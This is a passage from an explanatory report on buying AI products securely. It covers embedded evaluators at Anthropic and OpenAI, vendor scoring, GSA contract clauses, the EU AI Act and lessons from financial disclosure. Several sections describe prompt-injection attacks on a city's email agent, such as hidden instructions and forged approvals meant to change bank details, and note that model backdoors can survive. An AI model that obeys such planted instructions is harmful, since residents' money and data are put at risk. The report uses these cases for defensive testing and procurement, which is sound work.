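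METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, worked under similar terms at Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported that in private talks both companies had sought significant control over publication. They feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. A person who knew of earlier dealings with the laboratories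 told Reuters that, to judge a model's risk, outsiders can need some of the information that companies guard most closely.

The agreements that followed place evaluators inside the companies, on different terms.

| Evaluator | Access | What the developer controls | What the evaluator may tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Redaction of some information, but no veto | Whether findings depended on redacted information |
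| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affected the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations | Choice of staff, further access, redactions and any result about unreleased models | Which requests OpenAI refused, and the effect of redactions |

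The first row draws on Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For the second row, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the size and length of the pilot, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the rules on publication. Apollo Research also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell its staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently.

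Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce sends its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes to that committee. It also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, and both Mowshowitz and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) observe that the pilot falls short of that. Mowshowitz adds that the work of a fourth evaluator, Goodfire, looks much like a contract job, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

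METR's first results under the new arrangement at Anthropic show its value and its limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Customers would probably not have learned of that disagreement from Anthropic. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement on much of the evidence behind them.

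The city would learn less from these evaluators than it might expect given their access. They mostly study whether a model might work against its developer and how fast AI is speeding up research, and don't examine the products that other companies build. The ban on publishing results about unreleased models hardly affects the city, which can only buy released ones. Redactions matter more, but even an unredacted report wouldn't show whether a stranger's email can get product C to change a bank account.

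### The city's own trial

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tells auditors to confirm that a customer doesn't rely solely on its providers' audits. They should check that an independent assessment covers the customer's own settings at least once a year, and that the customer regularly tests its AI systems with attacks that reflect its own business. An organisation with an audit department could follow all of this, but the city's one security specialist needs a shorter version.

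For product C, the integrator could connect the agent to a test mailbox and a copy of the records database filled with fictitious residents. The specialist first logs in with the agent's own account and tries to change a resident's bank details without approval. If the database refuses the change, no email can get the agent to make it through that account. This test takes a few minutes and is more informative than sending the agent hundreds of test emails, because a database rule works the same way every time, unlike a model.

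The emails are still worth sending, because the agent can make other changes without approval. The specialist might spend two days testing the agent with messages that contain hidden instructions, forged approvals and requests to forward a resident's file. The specialist would then check the database and outgoing mail rather than trust the agent's replies. The city needs the vendor's written permission for the test, since many contracts forbid attacks on a hosted service. It should repeat the test when the agent's permissions or model change.

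An amateur's trial is good for finding wrong settings but less good for finding clever attacks. The vendor's outside tester has probably tried far more such attacks, though on a system with different permissions.

### Three bids for product C

In this invented example, three vendors, Alder, Birch and Cedar, offer the city an email agent and complete the same form. City staff score each answer from 0 to 10.

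| Question | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes the agent wait for approval? | An instruction to the model (2) | The database, but staff can approve changes in bulk (8) | The database, one change at a time (9) |
| How often did the agent obey hidden instructions? | 3 of 1,000 attempts, by its own staff (8) | Blank | 20 of 1,000 attempts, by an outside firm that adapted its attacks (7) |
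| Who keeps the emails, and for how long? | The vendor, for a day (9) | The vendor, for two days (9) | The model developer, for 30 days (6) |
| What incidents occurred last year? | None among 200 customers (9) | Blank | Three near misses among 40 customers (7) |
| Who has checked the company's security? | SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 (10) | SOC 2 (7) | Self-assessment only (5) |

If the city ignores blanks and averages the rest, Birch wins with 8.0. But a vendor can then raise its average by skipping any question on which it expects a low score. If the city scores each blank as zero, Birch comes last with 4.8. That is harsh if the vendor had a good reason for leaving a question blank, and next time Birch may write something vague to avoid the zero.

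The city could instead ask about the blank answers and give every bidder the same deadline to complete its form. Birch replies that its incident list is confidential but that the city may inspect it, and the list is short and well explained (8). Birch also admits that it has tested the model for hidden instructions but never the complete agent (3). Its average is now 7.0.

The ranking also depends on the weights. Suppose the city gives the question on approval 40% of the total, the question on hidden instructions 30% and the other three 10% each.

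| Blank answers | Equal weights | Weights favouring approval and hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Birch 8.0, Alder 7.6, Cedar 6.8 | Birch 8.0, Cedar 7.5, Alder 6.0 |
| Scored zero | Alder 7.6, Cedar 6.8, Birch 4.8 | Cedar 7.5, Alder 6.0, Birch 4.8 |
| Queried | Alder 7.6, Birch 7.0, Cedar 6.8 | Cedar 7.5, Birch 6.5, Alder 6.0 |

Each vendor wins under at least one method, although their products are the same. Even a small change in the weights can change the winner. Cedar overtakes Alder if the weight on approval rises from 20% to more than 28%, with the other four questions sharing the rest equally. Two sensible officials could easily differ by that much. The city should fix the weights and the treatment of blank answers before it opens any bids, so that nobody can pick the method that suits a favourite.

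### A good average with a fatal weakness

If the city weights the answers equally and queries any blanks, it would buy from Alder. Alder's certificates, clean record and careful handling of data make up for its score of 2 on approval. But the certificates don't protect anyone's bank account. Alder's agent waits for an employee's approval only because the model is instructed to, and a deceptive email can override that instruction. Even if only 3 in 1,000 such emails succeed, a fraudster who sends 1,000 has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

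Cedar's model obeyed hidden instructions nearly seven times as often, though this may only be because its tester was better. Those failures are less of a risk to the city because the database still blocks any change that needs approval. Averaging the two answers would miss this because it treats each as if it mattered separately.

The city can prevent the mistake with minimum requirements that a bid must meet before anyone calculates a score. For product C, two would do most of the work:

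- Something other than the model must enforce the wait for approval.
- The vendor must supply test results for hidden instructions against the complete product, in the version on offer.

Alder fails the first requirement and Birch the second. Both failures are fixable, so the city could give each vendor a few weeks to move the check into the database or to commission the missing test. This would also keep Cedar from becoming the only bidder, which would leave it no reason to lower its price.

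Minimum requirements work best when there are few of them. If each bidder has a 90% chance of meeting any one requirement, independently of the others, it has a 35% chance of meeting all ten. With three bidders, there would be a 28% chance that none qualified. The city would then be under pressure to waive a requirement, perhaps the wrong one. A certificate is a poor choice for a minimum requirement, because requiring one would exclude Cedar, the only vendor whose first bid met both of the requirements above.

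Cedar's lack of a certificate is still a reason for caution. At the invented rates used earlier, an uncertified vendor that has passed an outside test has a 63% chance of being secure. If Cedar also passed the city's own trial, and that trial were as accurate as the outside test and independent of it, the chance would rise to about 91%. The trial would take two days of the specialist's time.

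## Making disclosure binding: contract clauses and legal requirements

Suppose the city chooses Cedar for product C. Cedar's form describes the agent on the day of the bid. A month later, Cedar could switch models or the integrator could give the agent a new tool, and the city might not be told. Many software contracts also state that the signed document is the whole agreement, which can leave a bidder's written answers without legal force. To rely on the answers, the city has to make them part of the contract and require Cedar to keep them true.

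The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for federal agencies, spent much of 2026 writing terms of this kind. It published two drafts of its clause, 552.239-7001, before the final text took effect on 19 October.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" without defining the phrase. The draft gave contractors 30 days after winning a contract to disclose all the AI systems they used in the work. They had to report any confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours of discovery, send daily updates until they had resolved it, and keep the logs for at least 90 days. On request, they had to hand over existing documents such as system cards, known limitations and performance figures. If another company supplied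 the model, the contractor was responsible for that company's compliance too.

Most of the documents on GSA's list concerned compliance, privacy and bias. No item specifically covered how often prompt injection or other attacks succeeded, although a catch-all item about risks could have included it. The draft also let agencies find out for themselves by running their own automated tests on the product as their staff used it, and they could keep those tests secret. Secrecy prevents vendors from training their products to pass the tests, but it also makes the results hard for them to dispute.

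GSA published a second draft on 17 June that covered only LLMs that process government data, meaning what an agency puts into a model under the contract and what comes out. Product A would have fallen under the March draft but not this one, because its fraud score does not come from an LLM. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes exceptions for models inside common commercial products, such as word processors, and for models whose role is incidental to the purchase. The draft also divided suppliers into those that develop a model, host it, adapt it to a particular use or deliver the finished product, and required the main contractor to pass down different terms for each role.

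The final text appeared in late September as a class deviation, a change to GSA's buying rules that the agency can make before formal rulemaking. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) explains that it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes that rulemaking. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, says the clause applies only when the government is buying a product in which an LLM is a material feature and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The products it covers include agents and LLM-enabled document tools, but not models that contractors use only internally.

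| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | "AI capabilities" | LLMs that process government data, with two exceptions | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Contractor's duty for its suppliers | Responsible for their compliance | Due diligence, plus separate terms for four roles | Best efforts to vet them, plus terms for those that handle government data |
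| Reporting a breach of the clause | No separate duty | Any known breach, within 72 hours | Material violations, within 72 hours |
| Factual accuracy | Commercial efforts | The model "must be truthful" | Reasonable efforts |
| Suspending use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for the cost of removing the product | No cap | A cap, after notice and a chance to fix the problem | At most 25% of the affected order |

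### Duties, definitions and trade secrets

According to Wiley, contractors can show that they comply with the final clause through the terms they pass to subcontractors, attestations from those subcontractors, and records of their own checks. The contractor's records are the most informative of these if they include its questions and the replies. If compliance depends on how the agency sets up the product, the contractor must also supply guidance, documentation and the technical means to comply. A similar duty would help the city, because Cedar's database rule for approvals gives no protection if the integrator switches it off by mistake.

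GSA dropped its definitions of the four roles and instead defined a subcontractor as a supplier that processes, transmits or handles government data. If product B were a federal purchase, the developer that hosts its model would count as a subcontractor, because it receives employees' questions and the retrieved text. If the vendor ran a downloaded copy of the model on its own servers, the developer would receive no data and probably wouldn't count. The definition makes sense for confidentiality but works less well for poisoning, because a backdoor stays in the model whoever runs it. A buyer that copies the definition should also ask where a downloaded model came from and how the vendor checked it.

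The final clause also adds definitions of fully open models, open-weight models and open-source components. A fully open model has its design, weights, code and data available for inspection, while an open-weight model has only its weights available. Contractors needn't pass the clause's terms on foreign control down to suppliers of fully open models or open-source components, but Will notes that this exception doesn't cover open-weight models.

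Another new term, "government usage context", covers records created by the government's use of an LLM that reveal how the government works. Records can qualify in combination even if none is revealing alone. For example, one search for a landlord's name reveals little, but 50 searches by the city's fraud investigators in a week would suggest an investigation. A vendor that promised only to protect the documents the city uploads could still expose that pattern.

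Contractors also worried about their own secrets. The June draft exempted source code, model weights and trade secrets from disclosure. But it also gave the government ownership of everything the model produced under the contract, and IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (2026) argued that this endangered contractors' prompts, workflows and logs. Patents and copyright rarely protect such material, so a company that cannot keep it secret may lose legal protection for it.

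GSA partly met this objection. The final clause includes work the contractor developed independently of the contract, even after signing, in the contractor's protected material. It excludes that material, and technical information the system generates, from the government's outputs. Disputes over logs are still likely, since a record of an agent's steps can contain both a resident's data and traces of the vendor's design. The city could avoid such a dispute by owning the record of what the agent read, changed and sent, and letting Cedar keep ownership of its prompts.

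### What contractors objected to

Most objections to the June draft came from companies that would have had to comply with it. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, argued that a company that builds on a model cannot "flow up" requirements to the model's developer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) gave the example of a requirement that contractors certify within 30 days whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign laws, something developers typically don't tell their customers. The Coalition wanted protection for contractors whose developer refuses to cooperate.

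These groups have an obvious interest in lighter duties, but vendors told researchers studying the GovAI FactSheets much the same about their models' training data. The objection is strongest for facts that only the developer has, and weak for facts about the contractor's own product, such as what an agent can do without approval.

The Coalition also complained that contractors would have to report every known violation of the clause within 72 hours, including paperwork errors that put no data at risk. GSA limited the duty to material violations. That should make serious reports easier to notice, although contractors now make the initial decision about whether their own violations are material.

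A third complaint concerned the definition of an incident. The June draft still used FISMA's, which may not cover harm caused by an authorised agent. The Coalition asked for a separate category for AI-specific incidents, and buyers have reason to want one too.

Larger companies had other concerns. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those worried about the exclusion of open-source AI and about "unbiased AI principles", rules against ideological bias that stem from a 2025 executive order. Nvidia argued that obligations should follow the data rather than depend on who made the model, which is close to what GSA adopted for subcontractors. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), a contractors' association, asked for a phased start and objected to duties it considered unworkable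 for developers of open-weight models.

GSA removed most references to the principles, but critics still have objections. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase nobody has defined. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the final text a better balance, but thinks an official could still use it to put political pressure on a vendor. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, believes parts of the text could keep technology companies out of the public market. A security clause would have been easier to agree on if GSA had dealt with ideology separately.

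Softer duties can leave buyers uninformed. A contractor that asks a developer about a weakness may have made its "best efforts" even if it gets no reply. The city could require Cedar to hand over any unanswered questions, so that the city at least knows what Cedar couldn't find out.

### A signed form for software

The federal government had already tried a common form for software security. A 2021 executive order led the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to require agencies to obtain attestations from software producers, and CISA published the common form in March 2024. The producer's chief executive, or someone else with authority to bind the company, signed a statement that the company followed certain practices, such as developing software in secure environments, making a good-faith effort to maintain trusted supply chains, recording where components came from and checking for vulnerabilities.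 The signatory also promised to tell agencies if any part of the statement stopped being true.

A producer that couldn't sign for every practice could explain the gap and submit a plan to close it. It could also submit an assessment by an approved outside assessor. One document could serve many agencies, but it covered how a company developed software, not how well a particular product withstood attacks. The vendors of products B and C could both have signed it truthfully without testing their products against any hidden instructions.

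OMB withdrew the requirement in January 2026, calling the process unproven and burdensome. It argued that the process put compliance ahead of real investment in security and distracted agencies from setting requirements suited to their own risks. Agencies may still use the form.

There is little public evidence on whether the attestations made federal software safer. Companies had only about two years to use the final form, and a signature gives researchers little to measure. A form that collected test results and incident counts would have produced data to help decide whether to keep it. The episode also shows that a requirement set by a budget office's memorandum is easy to reverse, and vendors that invested in meeting this one may hesitate to invest in meeting the next.

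### Source information for predictive tools in health care

A rule that the US health department finalised in December 2023 comes closer to a disclosure form for product A. It applies to makers of certified health record software, the kind most American hospitals use. From January 2025, if such a company supplied a predictive tool with its software, it had to let users see 31 pieces of information about the tool. These include its purpose, the uses it isn't suitable for, the data behind it, how well it performed in tests and how often the developer updates it.

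This information reaches the clinicians who use the tool, which is an improvement on a document that stays with the purchasing department. But none of the 31 items describes attacks. A separate part of the rule lists security as one of eight subjects that developers must consider when they analyse and manage a tool's risks, and they publish only a summary of that work. The rule also requires less for tools from other companies. The record software must have room for their source information, but its maker doesn't have to obtain any information it lacks.

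In December 2025 the department proposed to remove these requirements as part of a wider effort to cut regulation and developers' costs. The rule had then been in effect for less than a year, which is very little time to learn whether the information changed anyone's decisions. A hospital should check whether the removal has become final before it cites the rule in a contract. It can still ask for the same 31 items, and developers that prepared them for 2025 should have most of the answers ready.

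### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act imposes its heaviest documentation duties on systems it classes as high-risk, separately from its rules for general-purpose models. These systems include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to reduce or reclaim them. If the city were in the EU, product A would probably count as high-risk. Product C might not if it only made routine changes to records, but its vendor would have to check closely how those changes affect a resident's claim.

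The Act entitles regulators and buyers to different documents. Before selling the system, the provider, usually the vendor, must write technical documentation covering its design, data, testing and cybersecurity measures. The provider must keep this documentation up to date and show it to the authorities on request. The buyer receives instructions for use, which must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that the buyer can expect, along with any known circumstances that could change them. A European city could therefore insist on information that American buyers can only negotiate for, although the Act doesn't prescribe which attacks to test or how many attempts to make.

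The Act also requires a provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system to reassess whether the system complies. If a product keeps learning, the changes don't trigger a new assessment as long as the provider planned and documented them in advance. Product A's yearly retraining could fall under that exception, but training it on a new kind of record probably wouldn't.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as benefits. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the duties until December 2027 for these uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, so there is no record yet of how useful the instructions are to buyers. A European city that buys product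 A before the duties begin can ask for the instructions by contract, and a vendor that plans to stay in the market will have to write them anyway.

### Keeping the answers current

GSA's March draft required 30 days' notice before a contractor added a new service provider or materially changed an existing one. For other material changes that weaken safeguards or make the product less truthful, both that draft and the final clause require notice within seven days after the contractor identifies the change. Suppose Cedar changes its model on 1 March, notices on 22 March that the new one obeys hidden instructions more often, and tells the city on 29 March. At 300 emails a day, the weakened agent would have read 8,400 emails before the city heard about it. Notice before a planned change lets the city test it first, but the city still needs notice afterwards of problems that nobody foresaw.

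The final clause gives agencies a period in which they can use both models, so that they have time to test the new one. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to provide access to a major new version at least 30 days before it retires the old one, or at least 15 days before for a minor version. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends the same arrangement to private buyers but warns that an agency without its own tests gains little from it. The city's specialist could repeat the two-day trial of product C during this period and compare the results with those of the first trial.

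Cedar doesn't control when the developer of its model retires it. When a developer does so, a contractor under GSA's clause has five business days to pass on the developer's notice and must make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. A contractor that used all five business days would leave its customer about 54 days to test the replacement. OpenAI also planned to shut down its Evals testing service on 30 November, so a buyer that relied on that service could have had to replace its tests and its model at the same time.

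A full new form after each update would be wasteful. If Cedar updates the agent 50 times a year and a complete form takes 20 hours, it would spend 1,000 hours on paperwork, and the city would have 50 forms to read. Most updates won't change any answer that matters. The city could ask for new answers only if one of the following changes:

- the model or its version
- whose text reaches the model
- what the agent can do without approval
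- who receives the city's data
- the result of a security test, if it gets worse

If four of the 50 updates meet this test and each takes five hours to describe, Cedar spends 20 hours a year. The city should also set an annual date for confirming the remaining answers, since several small changes can add up to a different product.

Incident reports also keep the answers current, by showing where they were wrong. For product C, the city would do better to use the broader definition of an incident from its questionnaire, which includes harm without an attacker. Cedar should report these incidents even when they happen to other customers, without naming them, because the same email could deceive the city's agent. To avoid the many trivial reports that the Coalition feared, Cedar could report actual harm within 72 hours and list near misses once a month.

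A report is more useful if the city can check it against the agent's own records. Paragraph (f) of the final GSA clause, as Zava describes it, requires a summary of the actions and sources that an agent records, available through a documented interface. It also says that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". This limit is acceptable because the city mainly needs to know which email the agent read and which record it then changed. The city should retrieve a summary during the trial to see what is missing.

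### When an answer is false

Cedar's answer might be false because it lied, because it didn't check, or because something changed after it signed. A contract should treat these cases differently. If every error carried a severe penalty, vendors would protect themselves with vague answers, and an honest vendor that reported its own mistake would fare no better than one that hid it. The city could let Cedar correct an innocent mistake without penalty if Cedar reports it promptly, and keep the heavy remedies for answers that Cedar knew were false or never checked.

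Those remedies have to outweigh what a vendor gains from a false answer. Suppose a false claim about approvals would win Cedar a contract with a profit of $60,000, and the city has a 20% chance of discovering it. If Cedar keeps the profit even when caught, the penalty must exceed $300,000 (60,000/0.2) to deter the false claim. If the city's own trial raises the chance of discovery to 60%, a penalty above $100,000 is enough. A small buyer that can't negotiate a large penalty can therefore partly compensate by testing.

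A cap on removal costs like GSA's can leave the buyer paying part of them. Under a similar term, a city that ended a $400,000 order could recover at most $100,000 of its removal costs. If disconnecting the agent and restoring the old process cost $150,000, the city would pay the other $50,000, plus any loss from the false answer. The power to suspend use may be worth more, because it stops the harm immediately and doesn't depend on a lawsuit.

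Vendors that sell to the US government face a stronger remedy under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes false claims for federal money can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a vendor that reports a test without asking its engineers whether they ran it risks liability. Employees and other insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. This is valuable for security because the vendor's employees are the people most likely to know that an answer is false.

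The False Claims Act has already been used in a case about product security. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses and falsely claimed that its software met cybersecurity standards. The government's case didn't depend on whether anyone had broken into a machine. A former Illumina employee brought the suit and received $1.9 million. Illumina settled without a finding of liability, so the case doesn't establish how a court would judge a similar claim about AI.

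The false statement must also matter to the government's decision to pay. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that if the government keeps paying in full despite knowing about a violation, that is very strong evidence that the violation didn't matter. A buyer should therefore state in the tender which answers are minimum requirements, and object in writing as soon as it learns that one is false. A vague answer such as "We take prompt injection seriously" would be nearly useless in court because it is harder to prove false than a specific one, such as "20 of 1,000 attempts succeeded against version 3.1".

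The federal Act may not protect the city. It can apply if federal money pays for part of a city's programme, as it does for many benefits, but the case then belongs to the federal government or to someone suing on its behalf. Many states have similar laws, some of which cover local governments' money. For most cities, the contract will be the first remedy.

### Terms for product C

The city's lawyer might start from these invented terms and adapt them to local law.

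| Subject | What Cedar agrees to |
|---|---|
| Status of the answers | The completed form is part of the contract and overrides Cedar's online terms. Cedar guarantees its answers about its own software. For the model, it guarantees that it has accurately passed on what the developer told it. |
| Approval | The records database will refuse any change to bank details that an employee has not approved. |
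| Planned changes | Cedar gives 30 days' notice of any change on the city's list, sends the corrected answers and lets the city test the new version beside the old one. |
| Urgent fixes | Cedar may install a security fix at once but must tell the city the same day. The city may stop the agent from editing records until it has repeated its tests. |
| Retired models | Cedar passes on the developer's notice within five business days. |
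| Incidents | Cedar reports harmful events within 72 hours, including those at other customers using the same version, and near misses every month. |
| Records | The city can retrieve a log of what the agent read, changed and sent for at least a year. |
| False answers | The city may suspend the agent immediately. If Cedar knew that an answer was false or didn't check it, the city may also end the contract and recover its full costs. |

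The first row is based on GSA's clause, which takes precedence over a contractor's conflicting policies and click-through agreements. Without a term like this, Cedar could change its obligations by updating a web page. The row also allows for the "flow up" problem, because Cedar can't guarantee what it can't check.

The integrator needs to sign matching terms, because Cedar can't guarantee what the agent can do if another company can add tools to it. The contracts should name one person at the city who must approve each new tool or permission, and the integrator should send Cedar the same notice it sends the city.

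Cedar may refuse some of these terms. GSA buys for the whole federal government and still had to soften its terms, while the city is one of about 40 customers. The city would do best to insist on the terms on approval, planned changes and incidents. Cedar already enforces approvals in its database, so keeping that promise would take almost no extra work. Giving notice of planned changes would be harder, because Cedar may have to run two versions at once for a month. If it won't do that for one city, several customers could ask for it together.

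## What financial disclosure rules can and cannot teach

A single city has little bargaining power over a vendor, and an ordinary shareholder has even less over a large company. But shareholders don't have to negotiate for information, because securities law makes listed companies publish it in a common format and holds them liable if it is false. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues at the AI Disclosures Project of the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, argue that standardised AI disclosures could build trust much as financial disclosures helped to build strong securities markets.

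### The parts of financial disclosure

The American system dates from the years after the 1929 stock market crash. The Securities Act of 1933 sets out what a company must tell investors when it offers shares to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires regular reports afterwards and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce the rules. A listed company now files an annual report on Form 10-K, quarterly reports on Form 10-Q, and a Form 8-K, usually within four business days of an important event.

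| Part | In American finance | Nearest counterpart in AI security |
|---|---|---|
| Common rules | Generally accepted accounting principles | Competing questionnaires, glossaries and lists of risks |
| Body that maintains them | The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) | Several, including NIST and OWASP |
| Outside auditors | Accounting firms, under inspection themselves | Certification bodies and security testers |
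| Regulator | The SEC | The EU's AI Office for general-purpose models; none for most American purchases |
| Liability for false statements | Lawsuits by investors and the SEC | The contract and, for federal money, the False Claims Act |
| Materiality | Would a reasonable investor think the fact important? | Would the answer change a buyer's decision? |

Accounting rules specify how a company turns events into numbers. If a vendor sells a three-year subscription for $300,000 and receives all the money on the first day, it must generally record $100,000 of revenue a year. Without such rules, two vendors with identical sales could report first-year revenue of $300,000 and $100,000, and both could defend the figure. Vendors that report "robustness" have no equivalent rules today, so two vendors with identical systems could report different results and defend both.

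FASB, a private body, has written American accounting rules since 1973. The SEC has the legal power to set them but relies on FASB's work. Since 2002 a compulsory fee on listed companies has paid for FASB, so a company that dislikes a proposed rule cannot threaten to withdraw its donation. FASB also sets a date for each change, so companies know which version applies to which year. In AI security, many bodies write definitions, but no single version is compulsory for every vendor, so a vendor can choose the one that suits it.

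A company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the Enron scandal showed that this arrangement can fail badly. In 2002 Congress made a committee of the company's directors responsible for hiring the auditor, banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect audit firms. No comparable rules cover the firms that test AI products. A tester can find a weakness in an email agent, sell the vendor a fix and then certify the result, and nobody routinely inspects the tester's work.

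One of these checks may soon apply to fewer companies. Larger listed companies need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors in the accounts. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* reports the SEC's estimate that a May 2026 proposal would remove this requirement for 26.7% of the companies that report to the agency. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026) adds that newly public companies would get lighter treatment for five years whatever their size. An auditor would still check a newly listed AI developer's accounts, but the developer could go five years without an outside opinion on its internal controls.

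Liability gives people besides the company a reason to check its statements. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood, and they don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. By contrast, if Cedar gives the city a false answer about approvals, its directors and bankers normally aren't personally liable.

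Materiality limits what companies must disclose. In 1976 the Supreme Court defined a material fact as one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In 1988 it added that companies should weigh an uncertain event's probability against its size. A 1% chance of losing $500 million may therefore matter more than a certain loss of $1 million.

### Did mandatory disclosure help investors?

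The economist George Stigler doubted that disclosure law helped investors. In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), he compared how large new share issues from 1923 to 1928, before the law, and from 1949 to 1955 performed against the market over five years. Buyers in both periods lost about a fifth of their money relative to the market in the first year. The later buyers did little better than the earlier ones, and no better if they held the shares for only a year or two.

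Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied the same year that Stigler's data contained errors and that the figures, read properly, supported regulation. Returns also varied less in the later period. This could mean that buyers better understood what they were buying, or that risky companies had stopped selling shares to the public. The comparison can't settle the matter, because a depression and a world war separate the two groups.

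George Benston's *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) had a tighter design, comparing companies that already published their sales before the 1934 Act with companies that did not. About 62% of the New York Stock Exchange companies he studied were in the first group. If compulsory disclosure helped investors, the shares of the second group should have behaved differently once the law applied. Benston found no meaningful effect. But the Act's other provisions, including liability for false statements, applied to both groups. The companies he studied were also the ones that needed the law least, since the exchange had its own rules and most of them already had auditors. A study of AI disclosure that looked only at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already publish long system cards, would have the same weakness.

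A later law provided a better test. Until 1964, companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers instead of on an exchange, were exempt from most of the reporting rules. Congress then extended the rules to the larger ones, at first those with more than $1 million in assets and at least 750 shareholders. In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen compared the most affected companies with similar listed companies that the law did not affect. Between when the law was proposed and when it took effect, the most affected companies' shares gained between 11.5% and 22.1% more than those of the listed companies. They also gained about 3.5% in the weeks around each company's announcement that it had begun to comply.

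This is the strongest evidence of the three, since it compares companies over the same years and includes many that had disclosed little. It shows that investors valued the rules. The economists could not tell how much of the gain came from better management and how much had moved from insiders to other shareholders.

Research on international accounting standards is more relevant to the question of a common form, because the companies already published accounts and mainly the rules for preparing them changed. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting around the World* (Holger Daske, Luzi Hail, Christian Leuz and Rodrigo Verdi, 2008) studied companies in 26 countries that had to adopt the standards, mostly from 2005. On average, their shares became easier to trade, but the benefits appeared only where companies had incentives to be transparent and the authorities enforced the law strictly.

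Hail and Leuz returned to the question with Hans Christensen in 2013 and found that the improvement in trading was limited to five EU countries that had strengthened enforcement at about the same time. Companies that faced stricter enforcement without changing their accounting standards saw similar improvements. Better enforcement, or something that accompanied it, therefore seems to have mattered more than the common standards. Buyers of AI may likewise gain little from agreeing on a disclosure form if nobody checks the answers.

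All these studies measure how investors fared, but the city wants fewer successful attacks. The closest evidence on that comes from American state laws that force organisations to tell people when their personal data has leaked. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) uses the different dates on which states passed these laws to estimate that they reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6.1% on average. Part of this small but useful effect may come from victims protecting themselves after a warning rather than from companies improving their security.

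### Boilerplate

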